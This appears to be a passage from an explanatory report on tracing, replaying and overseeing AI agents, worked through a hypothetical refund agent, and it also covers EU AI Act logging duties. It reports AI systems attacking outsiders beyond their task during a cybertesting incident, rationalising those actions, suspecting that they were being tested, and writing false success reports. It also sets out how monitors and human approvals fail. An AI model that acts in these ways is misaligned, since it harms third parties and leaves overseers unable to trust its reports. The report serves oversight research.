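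With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts sampled for the same question mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or a visual marker, drawing more samples hardly raised that chance. So some omissions look like incomplete reporting, while others probably have a deeper cause.

That is a good reason to take reasoning text seriously. It helps an investigator less, because the trace of the wrong refund contains one text rather than 16, and nothing shows whether that text is one of the complete ones.

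Barez and colleagues don't want people to stop reading these texts either. Their complaint is about treating them as sufficient. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers on models that reason in text, 217 relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. For a text to be a faithful explanation, they require four things, which can be applied to a sentence like "A-1074 is the customer's latest order, so I'll refund that one":

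- **Causal relevance:** if somebody changed the sentence, the refund would change.
- **Causal dependence:** the model chose A-1074 because of this reasoning, and hadn't already settled on it.
- **Completeness:** the text leaves out no important factor, such as the position of A-1074 in the list.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning is correct by the relevant standard. Here it isn't, because the customer had named another order.

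Barez and colleagues are less strict about soundness, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Soundness concerns the justification, and a reader can check it from the text alone. The other three criteria concern the cause, and a reader can't settle any of them by reading the sentence more closely.

The AISI investigation shows that the text can be useful but also misleading. In simulated tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both sometimes stopped short of attacking an outsider. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. Their actions in those runs look alike, but the reasons Mythos 5 gave suggest it would attack more often if attacking were easier.

 

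Reasoning text can also reassure a reader who should be worried. *Emergent Unfaithfulness (2026)* tested whether models stay faithful to a source document when they are inclined to disagree with it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Each of these texts looks responsible until a reader compares it with the original instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues report a similar problem from an earlier incident at Anthropic, where the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

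Asking the agent afterwards why it acted does not solve this problem. The model has no memory of the run, so at best it reads the trace as anyone else would and writes a plausible account. Some researchers have looked for signs that models can report on their own internal states. Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments in *LLM Introspection*, called the results "fairly messy", and found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection.

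#### Which text the customer gets

All of this assumes that the organisation has the reasoning text, which Solozobov's six example traces did not contain in usable form. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can store whatever the model writes, but access to a hosted model's reasoning depends on the provider, which may return a summary. AISI used 500 runs each of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with summarised reasoning to measure behaviour, and a further 100 with the full text whenever it wanted to analyse the reasoning.

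A summary adds another step at which information can be lost, as does keeping only the final reply. In a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. The shop should record which kind of text it has stored, since a later reader may not be able to tell a summary from the original.

### Can a reader find the step that mattered?

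One useful definition of the decisive step is the earliest one that, if somebody had corrected it, would have led to the right refund. Researchers call the search for it failure attribution. In the refund run, there are at least three possibilities:

- The model asked `lookup_order` for A-1074. The first model call went wrong, and everything after it followed.
- The model asked for A-1047, but the tool returned only A-1074. The fault lies in the order database or the tool's code.
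- The tool returned both orders correctly, and the model put the wrong one in the refund call.

The trace makes it easy to see which of these happened, and here it was the third. But a longer run may contain dozens of small mistakes, most of them harmless. A reader can see that a step was wrong, but the definition also requires that correcting it would have changed the outcome, and the reader can only guess at that until somebody tests it.

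Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence, and that claims drawn from logs need reference criteria and a way to validate them. For failure attribution, the obvious reference is a set of runs in which the faulty step is known. Gurram's experiment produced such runs by using software to change one argument of the first tool call. In a test environment, the shop could plant 50 faults at known steps, give the traces to its staff or to a diagnostic tool, and count how often they name the right step. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the result is probably an upper limit on accuracy for natural faults.

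Some failures have no single decisive step. Järviniemi and colleagues took 25 replayed runs of the AISI incident and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the model got with its task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. If a wrong conclusion builds up over 40 steps, correcting any one step may change very little.

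### Replay with one input changed

Replay turns the "if" into an experiment. Suppose the developer suspects that the model chose A-1074 because it came first in the list. The test goes like this:

1. Take the stored input to the model call that proposed the refund.
2. Run the same model on that input 50 times, without executing any tool call, and count how often it chooses A-1074.
3. Put A-1047 first in the list, leave everything else alone, and run the model another 50 times.
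4. Compare the two counts.

Say the model chooses A-1074 in 30 of the 50 original runs (60%) and in 2 of the 50 changed ones (4%). The order of the list then clearly makes a difference. It is also possible to estimate how likely it is that this particular refund would have been right with the other list:

(60% − 4%) ÷ 60% ≈ 93%

This assumes that the new list never causes an error that the old one would have avoided. The estimate is a probability, and a rough one because it comes from 100 runs. No number of replays can show for certain what happened inside the run that made the payment.

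The developer should also test a change that ought not to matter, such as rewording the customer's greeting. If that cuts the errors to 4% as well, the model's choice is fragile in general, and removing the list has no special effect. If an older message also mentions A-1074, the list and the message may each be enough to cause the error. Removing one at a time would then change nothing and make both seem irrelevant, so the developer has to remove them together.

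### How AISI tested an explanation

UK AISI's security team first noticed the July incident through unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

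In its reasoning text, Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", so perhaps it attacked them because it mistook them for part of the exercise. If that were the cause, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the original run up to just before the model submitted its malicious code. They replaced the summary's misleading words with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing could reach anyone outside. A run counted as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer's project, tried to, or prepared to. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

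| Added to the summary | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued the attack |
|---|---|
| 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| 16 clarifications and a section stating DO NOT ATTACK | 3 of 25 |

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. It attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, so the true attack rate under those conditions is at least 89%, with 95% confidence. The mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, if the model's answers are a fair measure of what it had understood.

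Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three runs in which the model ignored an explicit ban, which are the alarming ones for safety. The drop from 25 to 3 is just as interesting for the question of cause, because a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks while facts about the maintainer made no visible difference.

Their own explanation is "motivated reasoning": the model reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found none for thinking the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers have. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers suspect that training rewarded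 finishing tasks, but call their evidence indirect because they had no access to details of the training.

Other models behaved the same way as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would hurt somebody. An agent's answers to questions about the rules may therefore be a poor basis for approving it.

### Why replay is hard

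A model's output can vary between runs, so one replay shows almost nothing. It takes about 150 replays to be fairly sure of seeing an error that occurs in 2% of runs at least once, and many more to measure whether a change affects how often it occurs. AISI ran 2,250 replays to study one incident, 225 on each of ten models.

The model that acted may also no longer be available to investigators. AISI could still run Mythos 5 when it published its results, less than three months after the incident. A shop that investigates a refund after a year may find that the provider has retired the version it used, and a newer version is a poor substitute. In AISI's wider test, with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. An investigator with only the later model might have concluded that the original behaviour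 was a fluke.

Replaying a run is also difficult because its tools act on the outside world. The shop can't rerun `issue_refund` without paying again, and `lookup_order` now returns an order marked as refunded. As in release testing, the recorded results don't cover new calls, so those calls need simulated tools, which the model may notice. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs in the wider test that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay analysis because of such suspicions. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

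The wrong refund is an easier case than the AISI incident. The model specified A-1074 in its proposal, before the refund tool ran, so the developer can replay that single model call without simulating anything. The developer needs the exact input and settings, and the provider must still offer the same model version.

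## What human oversight needs from traces

A developer may spend an afternoon on replays to find out why the agent refunded order A-1074. An employee who oversees the agent has less time but a narrower question: should this refund go ahead? Oversight of an action is effective if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the action.
2. That person understands it well enough to judge it.
3. They have the authority and the technical means to stop or correct it.
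4. They act before the harm happens.

All four conditions have to hold for the same action. A support employee who spots the wrong order number but has no access to payments fails the third.

Traces help mainly with noticing and understanding. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines effective oversight by causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power (being able to influence the system) and epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation) largely overlap with the list above. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer, who has to stay attentive, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains, and want to do the job properly. Better traces won't fix the problem if an employee has little attention left after approving 200 refunds in a morning, or doesn't want to look closely because their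 bonus depends on clearing refunds quickly.

### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can approve a call before it runs, monitor the run as it happens, or review it afterwards.

| Condition | Approval | Monitoring | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every call that the harness refers to a person | What the monitor flags or the person happens to see | Anything in the record, including patterns across runs |
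| Understand | The arguments, but not the result | The run so far | The whole run and its outcome |
| Authority | Refuse the call | Stop the run | Reverse the action, compensate the customer, change the release |
| Act in time | Yes, if the harness waits for an answer | Only if the alert comes before the harmful call | Only if the harm takes time to happen |

An employee can prevent a mistaken card refund only if the agent needs approval before issuing it. But if the shop's vouchers become valid the next morning, an employee who reviews them in the evening can still cancel a mistaken one. Delaying an action's effect can therefore be as useful as reviewing it faster.

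Approval also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If the harness runs the call after ten minutes without an answer, the approval step only delays calls that nobody has approved.

### The wording of Article 14

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. A refund agent is probably not one, but the wording is a useful test for any agent. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. Its requirements match the four conditions fairly well:

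- **Notice:** overseers can monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies.
- **Understand:** they know its capacities and limits, can interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.
- **Authority:** they can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Act in time:** they can intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

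A safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a machine. Stopping the refund agent after `lookup_order` does no harm, but if somebody stops it after the payment and before the harness records the result, the next run may pay the customer again.

Article 14 mainly concerns what the design enables people to do, so a provider could supply every control and the overseers could still never use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses part of this gap by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a time limit for intervening or requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's risk, autonomy and context. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identifications, with exceptions.

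*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and too little on design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for approvals, because a paragraph about automation bias in the manual won't do much for someone who has to answer 50 requests an hour. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so there is little experience of how they work.

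### Do people check what they approve?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve its actions one by one. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though people also reject plans for reasons of taste.

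A better test is to plant a bad request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most requests, judged the same commands:

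| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers weren't risking their own projects, so people guarding real data may do better. Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its own product, and the announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is a strong reason to avoid asking for approval too often.

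Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let it run without approvals, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and warns against rules that require approval of every action.

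Interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who have switched off approvals have no requests to refuse, so some objections that used to be refusals will now appear as interruptions. These users may be supervising the work well without looking for dangerous commands.

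*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between each reviewer's earliest and latest tenth of reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

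Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. However, the number of comments depends on how many faults reviewers find as well as how hard they look. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. The study didn't measure code quality over time, so it can't separate the two explanations.

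Time pressure is also a factor. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner said they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Another thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

The shop should therefore ask for few approvals and test whether they work. It could send staff only refunds of $200 or more, and occasionally insert a fake request that names the wrong order and pays nothing if approved. The trace should record who approved each call, what the screen showed and how many seconds the person took to answer. A week of one-second approvals is a good reason to check whether the person is reading the requests, though a single one doesn't prove that they failed to read it.

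### Reading 409 alerts a day

Suppose the shop grows to 20,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 2% of the harmless ones. Each alert takes five minutes to read.

- Harmful runs flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless runs flagged: 19,990 × 0.02 ≈ 400
- Reading time: 409 × 5 minutes ≈ 34 hours

Five people would spend nearly their whole working day on these alerts, and about one alert in 45 would be genuine. The monitor is still very useful, because reading all 20,000 runs would take almost 1,700 hours.

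The false-alarm rate determines nearly all of the workload. Catching all ten harmful runs instead of nine would add one alert, whereas cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.5% would leave 109 alerts and about nine hours of reading. Either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate may be worse in practice, as with Gurram's rule-based monitor, which did no better than chance. Readers also make mistakes, and if they recognise 70% of the harmful runs they see, the shop catches about six of the ten.

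Ranking alerts by consequence and reversibility makes the work more manageable. The table uses an invented split of the same 409 alerts.

| Flagged action | Alerts | Harmful | What staff do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and hard to reverse, such as $180 to a new bank account | 41 | 5 | Read before payment, 5 minutes each | 3.4 |
| Large but reversible, such as an unused $180 voucher | 82 | 2 | Read the same day, 5 minutes each | 6.8 |
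| Small and hard to reverse, such as $15 to a card | 123 | 1 | Look for 1 minute each | 2.1 |
| Small and reversible | 163 | 1 | Read a random 16, 5 minutes each | 1.3 |
| Total | 409 | 9 | | 13.6 |

The total falls from 34 hours to less than 14, and the urgent group takes under four hours. Staff read only a tenth of the last group, so they will probably miss the harmful run in it. This is acceptable if the possible loss really is small, so the shop should rank repeated refunds to one customer or account by their combined amount.

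For many agents, the urgent group would be small. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a search for commands such as recursive deletions matched 0.3% of 355,942 actions by coding agents. The urgent group will be a much larger share of a refund agent's actions because its job is to pay out money.

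Software can rank alerts this way only if the trace contains the amount and the destination, which OpenTelemetry omits by default. Both values should come from the arguments the tool ran with. The shop can label each tool as reversible or irreversible when it approves the release, so that the ranking doesn't depend on how the agent describes its action.

### Violations spread over many runs

Suppose twelve customers each get a $90 refund, and all twelve refunds go to the same bank account. Each run passes the $200 rule, and a monitor that reads one run at a time has no reason to flag any of them. Grouping the day's refunds by destination account reveals the pattern. The trace needs only a keyed hash of the account number for this, as long as every run uses the same key.

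Finding a pattern nobody has thought of is harder. A developer guide from OpenAI describes how to use labels on individual traces to find failures that recur across the collection, such as a specialist agent missing the same signal in many runs. Its example uses invented traces from a system that handles electric vehicle orders, so it demonstrates the method without measuring how many violations the method finds.

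*Profiling coding agents via tool calls*, a talk by the monitoring vendor Datadog, reports a test on 656 runs by Claude models. Software compared the number, order and variety of tool calls with those in clean runs. On well-defined tasks, every run it flagged had misbehaved, though it may have missed others. The method was unreliable on vague tasks, and a known 30% slice of misaligned runs looked normal until somebody compared the outputs. The refund on A-1074 would probably look normal too, because it involves the same tools in the same order as a correct refund.

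Anthropic grouped 998,481 tool calls into clusters of similar actions and had a model rate each for risk and autonomy. This method shows typical use well but is poor at finding rare violations, because the system protects privacy by dropping clusters with too few calls or customers. Anthropic also could not reliably link separate requests into one agent session. A provider with this limitation could not connect the twelve refunds, so the shop has to search its own traces.

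### Short summaries or raw calls?

The argument for summaries is that people cope badly with full traces. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants saw every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed the child's price, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive.

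The case for raw calls is that an agent's own summary leaves out most of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any summary omits some detail, but these reports were about equally incomplete whether or not a developer later had to correct the work, so a reader can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it actually did.

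Some claims had no support in the logs. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, the agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command.

More structure in a summary doesn't automatically help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between designs. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The third study linked the list to the full trace. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (73% before, 77% after). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence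 rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Green check marks next to the requirements may have contributed, since the interface showed one whenever the trace contained a claim of success, even a false one.

The length of the run should decide whether a reviewer sees the raw calls or a summary first. A refund takes two or three calls with a few arguments, so a reviewer can read the calls next to the customer's message in less time than it would take to read a model's summary. For a coding session with 59 actions, most reviewers need a summary and a way to challenge it.

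### Contesting a model's summary

*HANSEL* (2026) points out that users can verify an agent's summary only by going back to what it actually did. If the summary and the trace are on separate screens, the reader has to find the relevant step and work out how it relates to the claim. The interface can do that work by linking every claim to a log entry. For the wrong refund, it might look like this:

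| Claim in the summary | Linked evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for a refund on A-1047 | The customer's message | Supported |
| I refunded $120 on that order | `issue_refund`: A-1074, 120, USD | Contradicted |
| The money has reached the customer's card | None; the agent never checked | Unverified |

The last row follows a proposal by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. A claim about an action needs a link to that action, and a claim about an outcome needs a link to the step that verified it. An interface could mark outcome claims that have no such step.

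Ordinary code should fill in the evidence column from the log, because a model that chooses the evidence for its own summary can select whatever fits. Using a second model to assign the status is also risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36% of them, while their model judge had accepted 67%. Simple matching rules couldn't settle these claims, so the rates don't apply to all claims, but the judge's leniency is a reason to use rules wherever they work.

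Alongside the summary, the reviewer needs a list, generated by code, of every call that changed something, because links to evidence don't reveal what the summary omits. Participants in the browser studies also valued seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted to know when it had looked for something and not found it.

In long runs, somebody still has to pick out the decisions worth a person's time. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested models on this task with 100 real coding sessions. Each model read a session up to the point where the user objected, then had to identify the decision behind the objection and the evidence for it. Sun and colleagues also built software that groups log entries into a demand, the agent's action and the response, and links each entry to its source. Most models did better with it, but none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any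 of the three measures. A reviewer who sees only the decisions a model has selected will therefore miss some that matter.

A reviewer's objection to a summary has to have an effect. When the reviewer marks "I refunded $120 on that order" as wrong, the harness should hold any further payments in that run and pass the case to someone who can recover the money. The record should keep the original summary, the objection and the evidence for each, because a later reader may need to check the reviewer's judgment too.

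## How much should be recorded, and for how long?

Every use of traces described so far is a reason to record more. Settling a refund dispute requires the amount, replay requires the model's exact input, and a reviewer wants the customer's message next to the call. But the same records hold addresses, account numbers and complaints, and a thief who gets into the trace store can take all of them. Customers may also dislike staff reading what they told the agent, even if nothing leaks.

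### What each field is worth

| Field | Who gains from the record | Who may suffer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | Customers in a dispute, developers who replay a run | The customer and anyone the message mentions |
| Tool arguments and results | Auditors, customers, developers | The customer, whose address and past orders may be in a result |
| Reasoning text | Developers looking for causes | Customers, if the model speculates about them |
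| Retrieved documents | Security staff looking for hidden instructions | People and companies the documents describe |
| Identity of the person represented | Auditors, customers whose account somebody misused | Customers, because staff can link all their runs |
| Policy version | Auditors, customers whose request the agent refused | Almost nobody |
| Denied calls | Security staff, customers whom a bad rule rejects | Customers, if staff blame them for what the agent tried |
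| State before and after | Customers, accountants | The customer, if software copies the whole account |

The policy version is the easiest field to justify recording, because it takes only a few bytes and describes the shop rather than the customer. Yet three of Solozobov's six example traces had no entry for the rule behind the action. The release identifier, tool name and time are just as harmless to record.

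Decisions about what to record should be made separately for tool arguments and results. The arguments of `issue_refund` are three short values, and staff can't settle a dispute without them. The result of `lookup_order` may include the customer's phone number, home address and full purchase history. The shop could keep only the parts of the result relevant to the refund, but a developer then couldn't replay the run exactly.

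Messages can also expose people who never dealt with the shop. A customer might write that a neighbour took in the parcel and can't come to the door because he has just left hospital. The trace now holds health information about the neighbour, who doesn't know that the agent exists.

An agent's reasoning text may not reflect what produced its action, and it can contain guesses such as "this customer is probably lying". It is most useful in the weeks after a release, when developers are looking for faults. There is little reason to keep it for years, or to show it to support staff.

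Storing copies of retrieved documents can bypass a company's access controls. If an agent in the personnel department reads a salary file and the harness stores the text, every engineer with access to the tracing tool can read the salaries. The harness can avoid this by recording the document's identifier, version and hash instead, which works well if the original system keeps old versions. But if a web page contained a hidden instruction and has since changed, the hash would show only that the page is different now.

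A denied call records what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what the customer asked for. Suppose a customer asks for $45, the agent requests $450, and the policy engine refuses. A fraud team that searches denials by customer might suspect this customer, so the log entry needs a link to the customer's original request.

The record of state can be very small. "Refunds on A-1047: $0 before, $120 after" is enough if both figures come from the payment system.

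### Is storage or sensitivity the constraint?

Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 runs a day with 30 calls each, and each call takes 8 KB to record:

20,000 × 30 × 8 KB = 4.8 GB a day

4.8 GB × 183 days ≈ 880 GB in six months

This fits on one ordinary disk. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, it costs about $22 a month.

The figure of 8 KB is too low if the company stores the full input to every model call. The earlier Exgentic example had 113,467 input tokens, which is roughly 450 KB at four bytes per token. If every call were that long, six months of records would take about 50 TB and cost around $1,200 a month to store. Most of this would be repetition, because the harness resends the conversation at each step. Software can avoid this by storing each message once and referring to it afterwards. The company would also be paying for 68 billion input tokens a day,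 which would cost far more than storage.

Tracing products that index every word charge much more than plain storage does, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, warns that logging adds complexity and can slow the system down. For most companies, though, the main constraint is the sensitivity of the data. They can buy more storage, but the 880 GB would contain about 3.7 million conversations, and a leak couldn't be undone.

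### Four positions

#### Keep everything

The best argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. CEN's draft says that "developers and stakeholders cannot fully know what is important to log" until the system is running. For example, a shop that discovers an altered refund tool, or a misleading summary in the model's input, needs records it had no particular reason to keep at the time.

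But keeping every conversation has risks. Nobody will dispute most of the 3.7 million, yet each one stored makes a leak more damaging, and opposing lawyers can demand whatever the company has kept. The company could instead keep everything for 30 days and then delete most of it. That would cover faults that staff notice quickly, but not a customer who writes in June about a refund from March.

#### Keep only names and identifiers

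Logging an agent's actions without the content of its messages is close to OpenTelemetry's default, which leaves out content unless someone opts in. A shop that does this has no stored messages for a thief to steal, but its developer still gets timings and its manager can still count refunds. If the shop also logs hashes of the prompt and tools, an auditor can check which release was running.

Refunds on orders A-1047 and A-1074 would look the same in a trace that records tool names without order details. Adding the order number, amount and currency to each refund entry fixes this with little loss of privacy. Tool names can also reveal sensitive information, since a tool called `book_oncology_visit` next to a patient number suggests an illness even if the call's content isn't recorded.

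#### Keep a sample

A random sample is good for measuring rates. If the shop keeps 2,000 of its 20,000 daily runs and 5% of all runs contain a wrong answer, the estimated rate will usually fall between 4% and 6%. The shop then stores a tenth of the messages it would store if it kept every run.

Sampling has to keep or drop whole runs, since sampling spans separately would leave fragments. The harness and the gateway also have to keep the same runs. If each independently keeps 10%, only 1% of runs will have both records, so staff can rarely compare them. Both can instead use the shared trace identifier to decide, for example by keeping every run whose identifier hashes to the lowest tenth of possible values.

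Sampling fails in individual disputes because a shop that keeps only 10% of its runs will have deleted the disputed run about nine times out of ten. A popular adjustment is to keep every run that ended in an error and 10% of the rest. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical day of runs.

| Kind of run | Runs | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a technical error | 400 | 400 | 100% |
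| Correct | 19,500 | 1,950 | 10% |
| Wrong refund that looks successful | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The adjustment doesn't make the software more likely to keep records of wrong refunds. When the agent refunds A-1074 instead of A-1047, the payment system returns a confirmation number and every span is marked as successful, so the software keeps the run one time in ten, as it would a correct one. The shop has every run that failed with a visible error, but many of those issued no refund.

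Patterns across runs suffer as well. In the earlier example, twelve customers each received $90 on the same bank account. Staff need at least two of those runs to notice the shared account, and the chance that two or more survive is

1 − 0.9¹² − 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 34%.

The stored runs also make the agent's failures look more common than they are. Errors are 2% of the day's runs but 17% of the stored ones, so anyone calculating the failure rate from stored runs has to count each success ten times.

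CEN's draft suggests varying the amount of logging with the situation, for example by logging more often during a cyberattack. This helps once somebody has detected an attack, but not with errors that come without warning, such as a mistaken refund.

#### Keep full content for consequential actions only

Under this position, the shop keeps full records of payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and decisions about people, and only names and identifiers for everything else. This limits the sensitive records to actions that are likely to be disputed. An agent that mostly answers questions about opening hours might need full records for one run in twenty.

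It needs some care to work:

- The cause of a wrong refund usually lies before the refund call, in the customer's message or the list of orders. The harness should therefore hold the whole run in temporary storage and save all of it once a consequential tool runs.
- Some harmful runs contain no action, such as one in which the agent replies "refund issued" without calling the tool. Denied calls, complaints and replies that claim a payment should also trigger a full record.
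- Somebody has to label the tools and may get it wrong. `lookup_order` seems harmless until the agent reads a stranger's address with it. A new tool should count as consequential until a person decides otherwise.

With these changes, this position seems the best of the four, provided the shop also keeps a few fields for every call and a small random sample of the supposedly harmless runs. The sample is meant to catch kinds of harm that nobody thought of when labelling the tools. This is a judgment about costs, not a measured result. For the refund agent, the saving is modest because most of its runs end in a payment.

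### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market;
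- the monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it.

Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd. Their logs must contain the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events matter. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that a log of the model's inputs and outputs, with details such as times, can serve all three purposes.

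Article 19 separately requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (*Article 19*, a copy of the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal). Article 26(6), also reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A company that builds and uses its own recruitment agent is both provider and deployer. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

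Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a company rents an agent and the vendor holds all the logs, Article 26(6) may require the company to keep very little. The company should ask for a contract term that gives it access to the logs.

#### Which agents, and from when?

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on whether it is an agent. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses that Annex III of the Act covers.

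| Agent | Do the logging duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Assesses whether a consumer can repay a loan | Yes |
| Runs a safety component of an electricity grid | Yes |
| Books rooms for job interviews | Probably not, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Issues refunds for a shop | Probably not |
| Writes code for a company's internal software | Probably not |

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those tied to EU product safety law, such as medical devices. The delay covers Article 12, which is in Section 2, and Articles 19 and 26, which are in Section 3. The stated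 reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already in use get a further exemption. If a company puts its recruitment agent into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. Agents meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether replacing the model, or adding a tool that rejects applicants automatically, would count as a significant change. The company would at least need release records to show what it changed and when.

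#### Do tool-call logs satisfy Article 12?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that logs don't record enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Logs usually contain inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to the paper, many serious failures come from problems outside these records, such as confusion over who was responsible or people not exercising oversight.

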